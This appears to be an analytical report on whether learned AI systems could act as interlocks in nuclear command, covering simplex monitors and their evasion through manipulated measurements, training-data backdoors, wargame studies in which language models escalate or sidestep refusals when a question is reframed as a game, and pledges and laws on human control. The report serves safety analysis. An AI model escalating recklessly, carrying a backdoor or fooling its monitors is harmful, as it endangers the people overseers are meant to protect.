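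High-reliability theorists can point out that no US nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but this record is limited evidence of safety. If the 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980 were comparable, the absence of a nuclear explosion would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 9% per accident. The theorists' better argument is about how organisations learn. Studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that crews kept serious accidents rare partly by reporting small errors promptly.

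By that standard, a long list of faults may be a good sign. Blair cites nearly 1,500 reports of safety problems with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, known as "Dull Sword" reports, as evidence of continuing danger. They covered mechanical failures, security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional. A force that hid its mistakes would have reported fewer, so we can't tell from the total alone which theory is right. The intentional violations are harder to see as a good sign, because they suggest that some people had decided a safeguard was not worth the trouble.

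## Can a learned AI system serve as an interlock?

Engineers can make a learned AI system an interlock by wiring it so that its output can only give or withhold permission, but this doesn't ensure that it would block the right things. Proposals for AI and nuclear safeguards often mix two ideas. One is to put fixed, simple barriers around AI, so that nothing it produces can move a weapon towards use. The other is to let AI do the blocking, for example by flagging an anomalous launch order or doubtful warning data. The two need different evidence because only the second depends on the AI's judgement.

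### Firebreaks around AI

Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech to Nobel laureates in Italy, he argued that nuclear-armed states should build automated "firebreaks" into their command systems. These would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approved it. He would also keep AI that assists early warning or launch systems physically disconnected from launch authority, and keep AI-assisted software out of nuclear target selection.

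A firebreak of this kind is an ordinary interlock, an AND gate with human approval as one input. People can trust the firebreak without understanding the AI, because an inspector can confirm that no cable runs from a computer to the launch equipment. This is far easier than confirming what a neural network will do.

The proposal is harder to apply to escalation than to launch. A simple device can recognise and stop a launch command because the command has a fixed format, but escalation has none. For example, a conventional strike on a radar may or may not bring a war closer to nuclear use, depending on what the radar does and what the other side believes. If recognising such an action took judgement, a simple barrier could not guard against it. The firebreak might then need a learned model itself, in which case the two ideas would no longer be distinct.

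Disconnection also does not stop AI from influencing the person who gives the approval. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. Kimball adds that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. This influence is presumably one reason he wants AI kept out of targeting as well.

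Kimball gives no technical design. In the later article, he suggests firebreaks as a subject for technical talks between governments. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project that is meant to produce a list of specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sets out policy options based on a discussion among more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026. One option is an administrative "firebreak" against "function creep", under which a tool introduced for maintenance or monitoring could not be used for decision-making without new tests and fresh authorisation. An AI interlock would need such a rule too, since officers who found its warnings useful might soon start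 asking it for advice.

### What a frozen network satisfies

An AI that checked launch orders would be validating a critical signal, for which the U.S. Air Force guidelines call for a full cross-check by independent verifiers. No chapter of the Air Force's software manual deals with machine learning, so its rules have to be applied by analogy.

Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers can then freeze the weights so that the network no longer learns while in service, which solves some of the certification problems.

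| U.S. Air Force rule | Does a frozen network comply? |
|---|---|
| Software must not be able to modify its own instructions | Yes |
| The copy in service must match the certified one | Yes, a bit-for-bit comparison works on weights |
| Software that cancels critical signals or sends safing commands must not use random execution | It can, if engineers fix the order of the arithmetic and remove random sampling |
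| New software should be in Ada, C or C++ | It can, for the program that runs the network |
| No general-purpose computer may affect critical signals | A small network could run on a dedicated processor; a large language model hardly could |
| Source code should be intelligible and easy to audit | Only the program that runs the network, not the weights |
| The system performs authorised functions "and nothing else" | Nobody can show this by reading the weights |

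Read literally, the ban on self-modifying code doesn't cover learning, because it applies to instructions and learning changes weights, which are data. But the Air Force counts parameters and data files that affect a weapon system's actions as software, and allows only certified configurations into service. A network that kept learning would no longer match its certified configuration after the first update.

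The main difficulty is auditing the system. The program that runs a network may be short and readable, but it mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and a verifier who inspected every one of them would learn very little. The manual's preferred check for unused code, confirming that tests have run every statement, is also of little use here, because almost every line of the program runs on every input and a single test could achieve nearly full coverage.

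Sabotage is a further problem. The Air Force tells developers to obtain compilers in ways that hide their purpose, so that nobody can plant malicious code in them. Training data would need similar protection, because poisoned data can embed a backdoor in a model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. A bit-for-bit comparison would not detect the backdoor, because it checks only that the delivered copy of the model matches the original.

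Testing can supply some of the missing evidence, but the specialists at the Washington meeting called AI models "spiky", meaning that a model can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. This unevenness makes general certification difficult, and the specialists favoured tests designed for each use, covering false alarms, manipulation, and changes in performance over time.

The Air Force already allows lighter scrutiny for some navigation inputs that can only block. The same treatment could be justified for a learned model whose only connection to the weapon was a single wire carrying a stop signal, but not for one that shared memory with the launch software or could alter the order it was checking.

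### A simple monitor for a complex controller

When engineers cannot fully verify a controller, they can instead limit what it can do. The best-known design for this is the simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. Run-time assurance is the general name for methods that check a system in this way while it operates.

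Suppose that x is the state of a machine, such as a robot's position and speed, and R is the set of states from which the safe controller can certainly bring it back to safety. The monitor checks the machine at intervals of length Δ. It leaves the complex controller in charge only if:

every state reachable from x within Δ lies inside R

When necessary, a safe controller takes over from the complex controller while recovery is still possible. This guarantee does not depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller can be a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not feasible.

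If engineers can prove safety for only a small R, the monitor will often interrupt a controller that was doing nothing dangerous, which is a form of false block. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots that follow a path. Its monitor can choose from several safe controllers, and the safe region is worked out for the current conditions, which gives the complex controller more room to operate. The system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, including with a learned controller trained by imitating examples.

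Shielding, a related method, enforces rules about sequences, such as "never do B before A", by blocking or correcting any action that would break them. Under an Air Force rule of this form, software may assemble a prearm signal only after an operator acts. A shield could enforce that rule even if the chain included a learned system.

All these methods assume that engineers can define the safe states in advance and that the monitor can tell which state the system is in. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on mobile-phone networks, examines the second assumption. Earlier guarantees allowed for imperfect measurements but assumed the errors were random. Engineers can estimate how often random errors will make the monitor fail. If an attacker controls the measurements, that estimate no longer applies, and the monitor may be unable to evaluate its switching rule at all.

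Both assumptions are reasonable for the weapon itself. A locked, unarmed weapon is in a safe state, and simple sensors can confirm that state. The Air Force's suggested "keep alive" device works much like a simplex monitor.

The safe state is harder to define when the decision is whether to retaliate. Waiting is safe if the warning is false, but if the warning is true, a country that waits could lose any missiles in fixed silos. Submarines make waiting safer, and in that sense they provide the fallback that a simplex design needs.

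An AI that blocks also reverses the simplex arrangement, because the learned part becomes the monitor. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar design for cloud computing, where a gate checks changes that AI agents propose before they take effect. The gate enforces the procedure for admitting a change, but judging whether the change makes sense remains probabilistic. In a nuclear version, engineers could likewise prove that nothing passes the gate without permission, but not that the model gives or refuses permission correctly.

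### Language models in simulated crises

Several groups have tested how large language models behave in nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

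No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although all of them sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. Testing such a model without time pressure might therefore reveal little about how it would perform in a ten-minute crisis.

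*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country being advised and the framing to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, and most of these choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

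The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of this variation came from the test, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that makes answers partly random. Engineers could remove the randomness from an interlock, but sensitivity to the order of the options would be harder to remove.

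*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the prompt. Nine models each advised a fictional nuclear-armed country facing an opponent without nuclear weapons, after the same nine rounds of history. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

In that experiment, several models refused to say whether to launch when asked directly, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal is a crude block, and these refusals depended on how the question was worded.

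These results are strong evidence against letting a language model initiate nuclear use. They are much weaker evidence about using one to block it, because none of the headline measures is an error rate for blocking. Jensen and colleagues state that their questions have no correct answers, but an interlock's task does, since an order is either genuine or forged and an attack is either under way or not. A model that always recommended restraint would have a nuclear-option rate of zero, yet as an interlock it would block every valid order. A model that escalated recklessly in a game might still be good at detecting a corrupted radar track.

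Part of Payne's simulation comes closer to testing whether a model could serve as an interlock. The software randomly replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model was told it was an accident. The opposing model had to judge whether the move was deliberate. A study of blocking would give a model many such cases with known answers and count how often it mistook an accident for a deliberate move, and how often it made the opposite mistake.

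### What an AI block could catch

AI could be useful where an order or a warning passes every formal check and is still wrong. An order can carry a correct code that someone has stolen, or it can rest on a warning that came from a training exercise. Checking the code that authenticates a message only requires comparing two numbers, so a learned model would add nothing there.

The main attraction of a learned model is that it can compare thousands of sensor readings in seconds, which matters if a president has under ten minutes to decide. Shanahan accepts that AI might be stabilising if it improved early warning and detected other countries' forces more consistently. The participants at the Washington meeting disagreed that faster is always better, since one pointed out that slow human channels give diplomacy time to work. An AI interlock could find a problem quickly and still slow down the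 response.

The false alarms of the Cold War suggest roughly how much a learned model would add to fixed rules. A fixed rule that compared the displays with the sensors would have caught the exercise data of 1979, and a simple plausibility check could have flagged the changing missile numbers of 1980. Only the 1983 alarm, caused by sunlight on clouds, seems suited to a learned model. The model would still have needed examples of similar reflections, and the designers had not foreseen the problem.

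How much a flag should change a leader's mind depends on how common real attacks are. Let r be the share of serious warnings that are real, d the share of false warnings that the model flags, and f the share of real ones that it flags by mistake. If the model raises no flag, the chance that the attack is real is:

r(1 − f) / [r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − d)]

Suppose that one serious warning in 100 is real, and that the model flags 95% of false warnings and 5% of real ones. A flag is then strong evidence that a warning is false, because only about 1 in 1,900 flagged warnings is real. But an unflagged warning still has only a 16% chance of being real, even though the model's error rates seem low.

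### False blocks and manipulation

An anomaly detector flags whatever differs from past data, and a genuine order to launch a nuclear attack would differ from almost everything in the record. No country has suffered a large nuclear attack or ordered a response to one. Developers would have to train the model on exercises and simulations, and it might learn features that appear only in exercises. In a real war, with damaged sensors and broken communications, it could flag everything as anomalous.

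Testing could not establish whether a learned AI system is reliable enough to serve as an interlock. Even to support a claim that it wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 genuine launch orders, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 such orders without a failure, and they have none.

An enemy could also try to cause a false block. The Federation's memo warns that manipulated inputs can distort AI analysis of early-warning data, and that the opacity of large models can hide the distortion. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fabricated audio or video of leaders and tailored disinformation to influence warning indicators. Such forgeries are a reason to have a tool that detects them, but an adversary could also use them to make a genuine order look suspicious. Adding more models may not help much. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that learned components are prone to shared design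 faults that copying does not remove, and it favours combining different methods or sensors.

Designers could limit the damage by putting a fixed limit on the model itself. Let H be an order that has passed every existing check, G the model's agreement, C an override by authorised people and T the end of a short, fixed delay. The order goes ahead when:

H AND (G OR C OR T)

The model can then only delay an order and prompt people to review it. When the delay ends, the order no longer needs the model's clearance but still needs every other approval, so the timer does not initiate a launch, unlike one that stands in for a second crew's vote. The gate, the override and the timer are simple enough to certify with existing methods. Verifiers would still have to show that the model had no other route to the weapon, but not that its assessments were sound.

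Delaying an order is probably the most that a learned model could safely do with it. This is a weak safeguard, because a forged order would still go ahead after the delay unless someone used the time to stop it. A permanent veto would be stronger, but it would let a model nobody can audit block a president's order. Using the model to flag doubtful warning data before anyone gives an order avoids that problem. The Washington meeting's list of lower-risk uses also includes anomaly detection.

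### When people relax

A model that only raises objections can still make people less careful. An officer who sees no objection may take a warning as confirmed, although in the example above the warning would still probably be false. This is a form of automation bias, or overtrust in machines, which usually comes up as a danger of AI that recommends action.

Officers may also check less carefully themselves, as Sagan warned about added safeguards in general. Suppose that officers notice a share h of false warnings and the model notices a share a. If they miss things independently, the share that gets past both is:

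(1 − h) × (1 − a)

| Officers notice | Model notices | False warnings that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | No model | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 2% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 80% | 12% |

If officers' own detection rate fell from 90% to below 50%, the country would be worse off with the model than without it. The real threshold is probably higher than 50%, because some warnings would fool both the model and the officers.

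The Federation's memo describes how this kind of deference can shift a person from making the decision to watching the machine make it. It recommends testing AI with operators in conditions close to real use, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Tests of a blocking system would have to include false warnings that the model misses, because officers have to notice those without its help.

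## Do state commitments and laws draw this line?

No pledge or law now in force clearly separates automation that can start a nuclear launch from automation that can only block one. Most nuclear-armed states have instead promised some form of human control. Some promise it only for the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and others for every step that informs or carries out that decision.

Three cases bring out the differences:

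- Automatic safing: software on a bomber finds a fault it cannot recover from and makes the weapon safe, although nobody in the crew has acted.
- Rule-based retaliation: fixed rules pass launch authority to a bunker crew after sensors detect nuclear explosions and headquarters falls silent, as Perimeter reportedly does.
- AI veto: a learned model cancels a launch that a president has validly ordered.

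A rule against automation that can start a launch would prohibit the rule-based retaliation but not the other two. The AI veto cannot start a launch, but a government may still have good reasons to ban it, because it could wrongly block one.

### National pledges

The US pledge covers stopping nuclear use as well as starting it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep humans in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The Arms Control Association has collected this and similar statements from other states. The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, in its report to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but dropped "all actions critical to" and added "in all cases". The new wording makes it harder to argue that a particular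 step is too minor to need a human.

| Who made the statement | When | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2022, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate" or "terminate" nuclear use |
| Britain | June 2022 | The weapons, through "human political control" "at all times" |
| Britain, France and the United States | August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use |
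| United States and China | November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| India | February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | After December 2024 | "Nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

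Only the American pledge uses the word "terminate." Its drafters presumably had in mind a president who wants to end a nuclear exchange and needs people to carry out that order. Taken literally, the pledge rules out the AI veto, because the model would end nuclear use with no human in the loop. It would also rule out automatic safing on a bomber carrying out a president's order. But the Air Force already expected its software to issue such safing commands when the administration made the pledge, so the government evidently saw no conflict. Officials could say that a response to a fault isn't a presidential decision, or that the crew's intent to make the weapon safe is implicit, but the pledge's wording includes neither exception.

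The pledge addresses rule-based retaliation only indirectly. It covers the president's decisions, while a system like Perimeter is meant for a situation in which no leader is left to decide. Still, if a crew relied on sensors alone to learn of an attack, no human would be "informing" its decision, so the pledge probably excludes such a system.

The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is much narrower. It allows a safing command, because that is not a decision to use a weapon. It also seems to allow Perimeter, because the bunker crew decides whether to launch. It is unclear whether the statement allows the AI veto, because the president would have decided freely but the model would have kept his decision from taking effect.

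Britain's promise of "political" control would exclude officers acting on their own authority. British submarine commanders might act on a letter after the government had been destroyed, but Britain could presumably call this political control because the prime minister wrote the letter. Russia could similarly argue that Perimeter is under political control because leaders switched it on.

Russia's statement describes what the country already does, so Moscow evidently thinks its present systems comply. A bunker crew that makes the final decision would fit the phrase "a decisive role". Russia has also opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection is fair, but "decisive role" is no more precise.

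China says the purpose of human control is "to prevent unauthorized actions". Interlocks have the same purpose, so this may be the wording most favourable to them. It is also vague, because China does not explain which weapons systems are "relevant", and the "ultimate responsibility" it assigns to humans could belong to someone who switched on an automatic system months earlier.

India has worded its position in two ways in one year. Its February statement covered all "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which might include a computer's decision to lock a weapon. On 19 October 2026 its representative told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. The October wording leaves room for automation that blocks use. Pakistan has said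 that it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges other states to endorse it, but this is not an explicit promise about its own weapons. It also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI, whose wording closely follows the joint British, French and American text.

These readings all depend on what "human control" means, and states have not agreed on that. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that states had yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. One government might take human control to mean a person in the loop, while another might take it to mean a person on the loop, who can only object.

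### "Positive human actions" in American law

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the existing principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

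"Positive human actions" is a stricter test than "human in the loop" because it requires someone to act before a launch can happen. A system that launched unless an officer objected would fail this test. An interlock would pass, even if it used AI, because it adds a condition for launch without removing the need for human action.

However, the clause is a policy statement that uses the word "should", not a prohibition, and it applies only to AI. It would not cover a retaliatory system built from seismic sensors and timers.

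### A close reading of resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution's two main paragraphs differ in scope.

In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". Because of the word "including", the demand also covers older systems without AI, such as Perimeter. Russia could reply that leaders activate Perimeter and a crew operates it. But nobody oversees the crew once it loses contact with headquarters.

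Paragraph 1 is also compatible with automatic safing, since it calls for control over systems, not over each action they take. A crew that can review a fault and re-establish its consent still controls the system. An AI veto would probably be compatible too if authorised people could override it, but not otherwise.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The clause applies only to command systems "that integrate artificial intelligence", so it does not cover a purely rule-based trigger in a system without AI. It could cover that trigger later if a government added AI to the command system containing it.

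The clause has other weaknesses. It covers initiating "decisions on the use" of weapons, not initiating their use. A decision not to launch is arguably a decision on use, so an AI that only blocked a launch might breach the clause. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say that paragraph 2 is not addressed to them.

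Governments may also disagree about what counts as a command system. Su and colleagues write that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and managing forces.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports the reasons several of them gave.

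| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the issue among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems and differences in how states run and disclose them |

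The complaint about benefits is accurate. The Assembly acknowledged that AI could help verify disarmament, but not that it could make a command system safer, for example by catching a false alarm. An explicit exception for automation that can only block a launch would have met part of this objection. It might not have changed many votes, because the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's concern that that resolution could lead to "a global governance regime".

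The resolution is not binding. It put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 81st session, which began in September 2026, but it is unclear whether that session has produced a follow-up resolution. In early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for nuclear weapons to remain fully under human control. ETV Bharat (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

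### Bills in the US Congress

In May 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch (Congress Docket, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, 2023).

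Despite its title, the bill would have applied to autonomous systems whether or not they used AI, so it could have covered a rule-based launcher. It would not have restricted interlocks. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that the bill would turn the 2022 posture review into law, but it would have codified the review only in part, because the review also covers decisions to terminate nuclear use. The House version had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee on the day Markey introduced it and got no further. Both versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

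The idea returned in the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would bar autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Of all these texts, the bill comes closest to separating starting nuclear use from blocking it. This ban would not prohibit automatic safing or the AI veto. It would forbid a fully automatic retaliatory launch, but perhaps not a transfer of authority to a crew that then made the decision.

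Frankel's idea was to destroy a wrongly launched missile with a very small nuclear explosion in space. Because the bill includes the word "detonation", it would also forbid a machine from making that decision.

According to Liang's summary, the committee would also require covered systems to have ways for people to intervene and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". This makes sense for a weapon that selects its own targets, but for an AI interlock it could mean building in an override. Designers may want an override for a model they cannot audit, but they would not want one for a stronglink.

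Other senators drew the line elsewhere. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a bill that treats any Pentagon use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence", so an AI that could only block a launch would fall into the same category as one that could start it. The bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that ban. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a ban on using AI for "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", which would not cover an automated launch system that doesn't use AI.

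None of this is law yet. The House version of the defence bill, which passed in July by 216 votes to 212, is less specific about autonomy and tells the Pentagon to update its existing directive. The Senate failed to take up its committee's version. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and both bills will expire if Congress does not pass a final one before 3 January 2027. The ban would have a good chance of returning in the next Congress, because Senator Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the text on which the Senate committee based it, is in line to chair that committee.

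### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, AI researchers and religious leaders, met at the Vatican and adopted the Rome Declaration. They state in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) that an automated system should never make "the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon". They also call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems.

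A commitment that covers only the "final" decision permits Perimeter, because its crew decides last. The declaration does not define "reckless." If the term means integration that removes meaningful human control, a limited AI interlock with a human override would be acceptable. But without a definition, a government could describe almost any system of its own as careful.

The participants went further than most governments on false warnings by calling for nuclear-armed states to give leaders more time to decide and to move away from launching on warning. These changes would reduce the danger that a leader gives a valid launch order because of a false alarm, which a ban on machine decisions cannot prevent. The declaration is not binding, and *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes a researcher at the European Leadership Network who thinks its value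 depends on governments turning the principles into rules.

### How the texts handle the three cases

| Text | Automatic safing | Rule-based retaliation | AI veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pledge (2022, 2026) | Forbidden if read literally | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Allowed | Allowed, since a crew decides | Unclear |
| Section 1638, human-action clause | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |
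| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | Allowed | Covered, though Russia could claim to comply | Allowed only with a human override |
| Resolution 80/23, "initiate" clause | Allowed | Not covered without AI | Unclear |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill (2023) | Allowed | Covered, but a crew might satisfy it | Allowed |
| Senate committee's ban (2026) | Allowed | Forbidden only if no crew decides | Allowed |
| Rome Declaration, "final decision" | Allowed | Allowed, since a crew decides | Probably allowed |

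Only the US pledge could rule out a useful interlock that exists today, and only if it is read literally. More often, commitments and laws fail to cover an older system such as Perimeter, either because they apply only to AI or because they address only who makes the final decision.

Drafters could fix both problems with a rule that no machine, with or without AI, may meet a launch condition that would otherwise require a human order. The rule could exempt automation that can only prevent, delay or cancel a launch. Russia would probably reject it because it would prohibit Perimeter's transfer of authority. The United States might have to explain its Minuteman timer, if Blair is right that a single crew's vote eventually takes effect.

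### Limiting the probability of an accidental launch

A government could follow a rule requiring human control and still launch by mistake, because the human may believe a false warning. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, therefore propose limiting the risk directly. States would agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, then set a measurable ceiling, such as an annual chance of accidental launch below one in 10 million.

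They take the idea from civil nuclear power. American regulators once told operators which safety features to install. After a 1975 study estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents, regulators gradually moved towards setting required results and letting operators choose how to achieve them. By 1986 they had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. The regulator illustrates the approach with a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, leaving the maker to choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

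For nuclear command, analysts would draw an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and follows each safeguard that might catch the error. If λ is the number of such errors a year, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the chances that each safeguard misses one that got past the safeguards before it, the yearly risk from this cause is:

λ × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

Suppose a serious false threat report appears once in ten years. Automatic checks miss one in 100, operators miss one in 100 of those, and leaders act on one in 100 of those that get past both. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million a year, which equals the limit. If operators trust the automatic checks too much and miss one in ten instead, the risk is ten times the limit. The limit covers all causes together, so each one would have to stay well below it.

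The proposal has the advantage of covering both old and new technology, including Perimeter. It also covers cases the pledges fail to address, like the example, in which false data leads to a launch even though people stay in the loop. Saltini and Pan also want to keep layers of independent safeguards, as reactor regulators do, rather than rely on the number alone.

It would be hard to show that a state meets the limit. Under the 3/N rule, supporting a claim of one in 10 million a year at 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure. Analysts would instead have to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail and assume that the safeguards fail independently. Reactor engineers can at least draw on many reactors and years of data on parts that break. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that confident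 estimates may be impossible. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

A limit on accidental launches also doesn't cover false blocks, so an AI veto that stopped every valid order would meet it. Any state that relies on nuclear deterrence would want a second limit, on how often a valid order fails.

The figure is less reassuring for the world as a whole. If nine nuclear-armed states each had a one in 10 million risk of an accidental launch per year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about one in 22,000.

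### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Saltini and Pan wanted the United States and China to agree on safety goals first and then bring in other states. The two governments started talking about AI in the autumn of 2026, but not about numerical limits, as far as is publicly known. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a new dialogue with China and a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. He reportedly also expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the arrangements have no mechanism for enforcement or verification.

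Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

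The new formula is broader than the one from 2024, since it covers all military decisions, but its requirement is weaker. A person who is "involved" in a decision might not control it. The officers in Perimeter's bunker would certainly be involved. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would also require a person to take part before software made a faulty weapon safe, which probably nobody intended.

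### What could be verified

Saltini and Pan point out that there is no simple way to verify a pledge of human control. To confirm that no machine can start a launch, an inspector would have to rule out every route from a computer's output to a weapon. This would require access to the whole command system, including software that governments guard closely.

A narrower claim would be easier to check. Suppose that every launch of a particular missile has to pass through a gate that only a person can operate. Let H be that person's action and X everything else in the command system. A launch then requires:

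H AND X

The missile cannot launch without H, whatever X contains, so the government could keep X secret. The inspector would need to examine the gate and confirm that nothing bypassed it.

| Claim | What an outsider would need | Could it work? |
|---|---|---|
| The state has a published rule against initiating automation | The document | Yes, but it shows only what the state promises |
| People must operate a switch before this missile can launch | Access to the missile and its switch | Perhaps for silos, hardly for submarines at sea |
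| No machine can start a launch anywhere in the force | The whole command system and its software | Very unlikely |
| The risk of accidental launch is below one in 10 million a year | The full risk analysis and the evidence behind it | No, on present methods |

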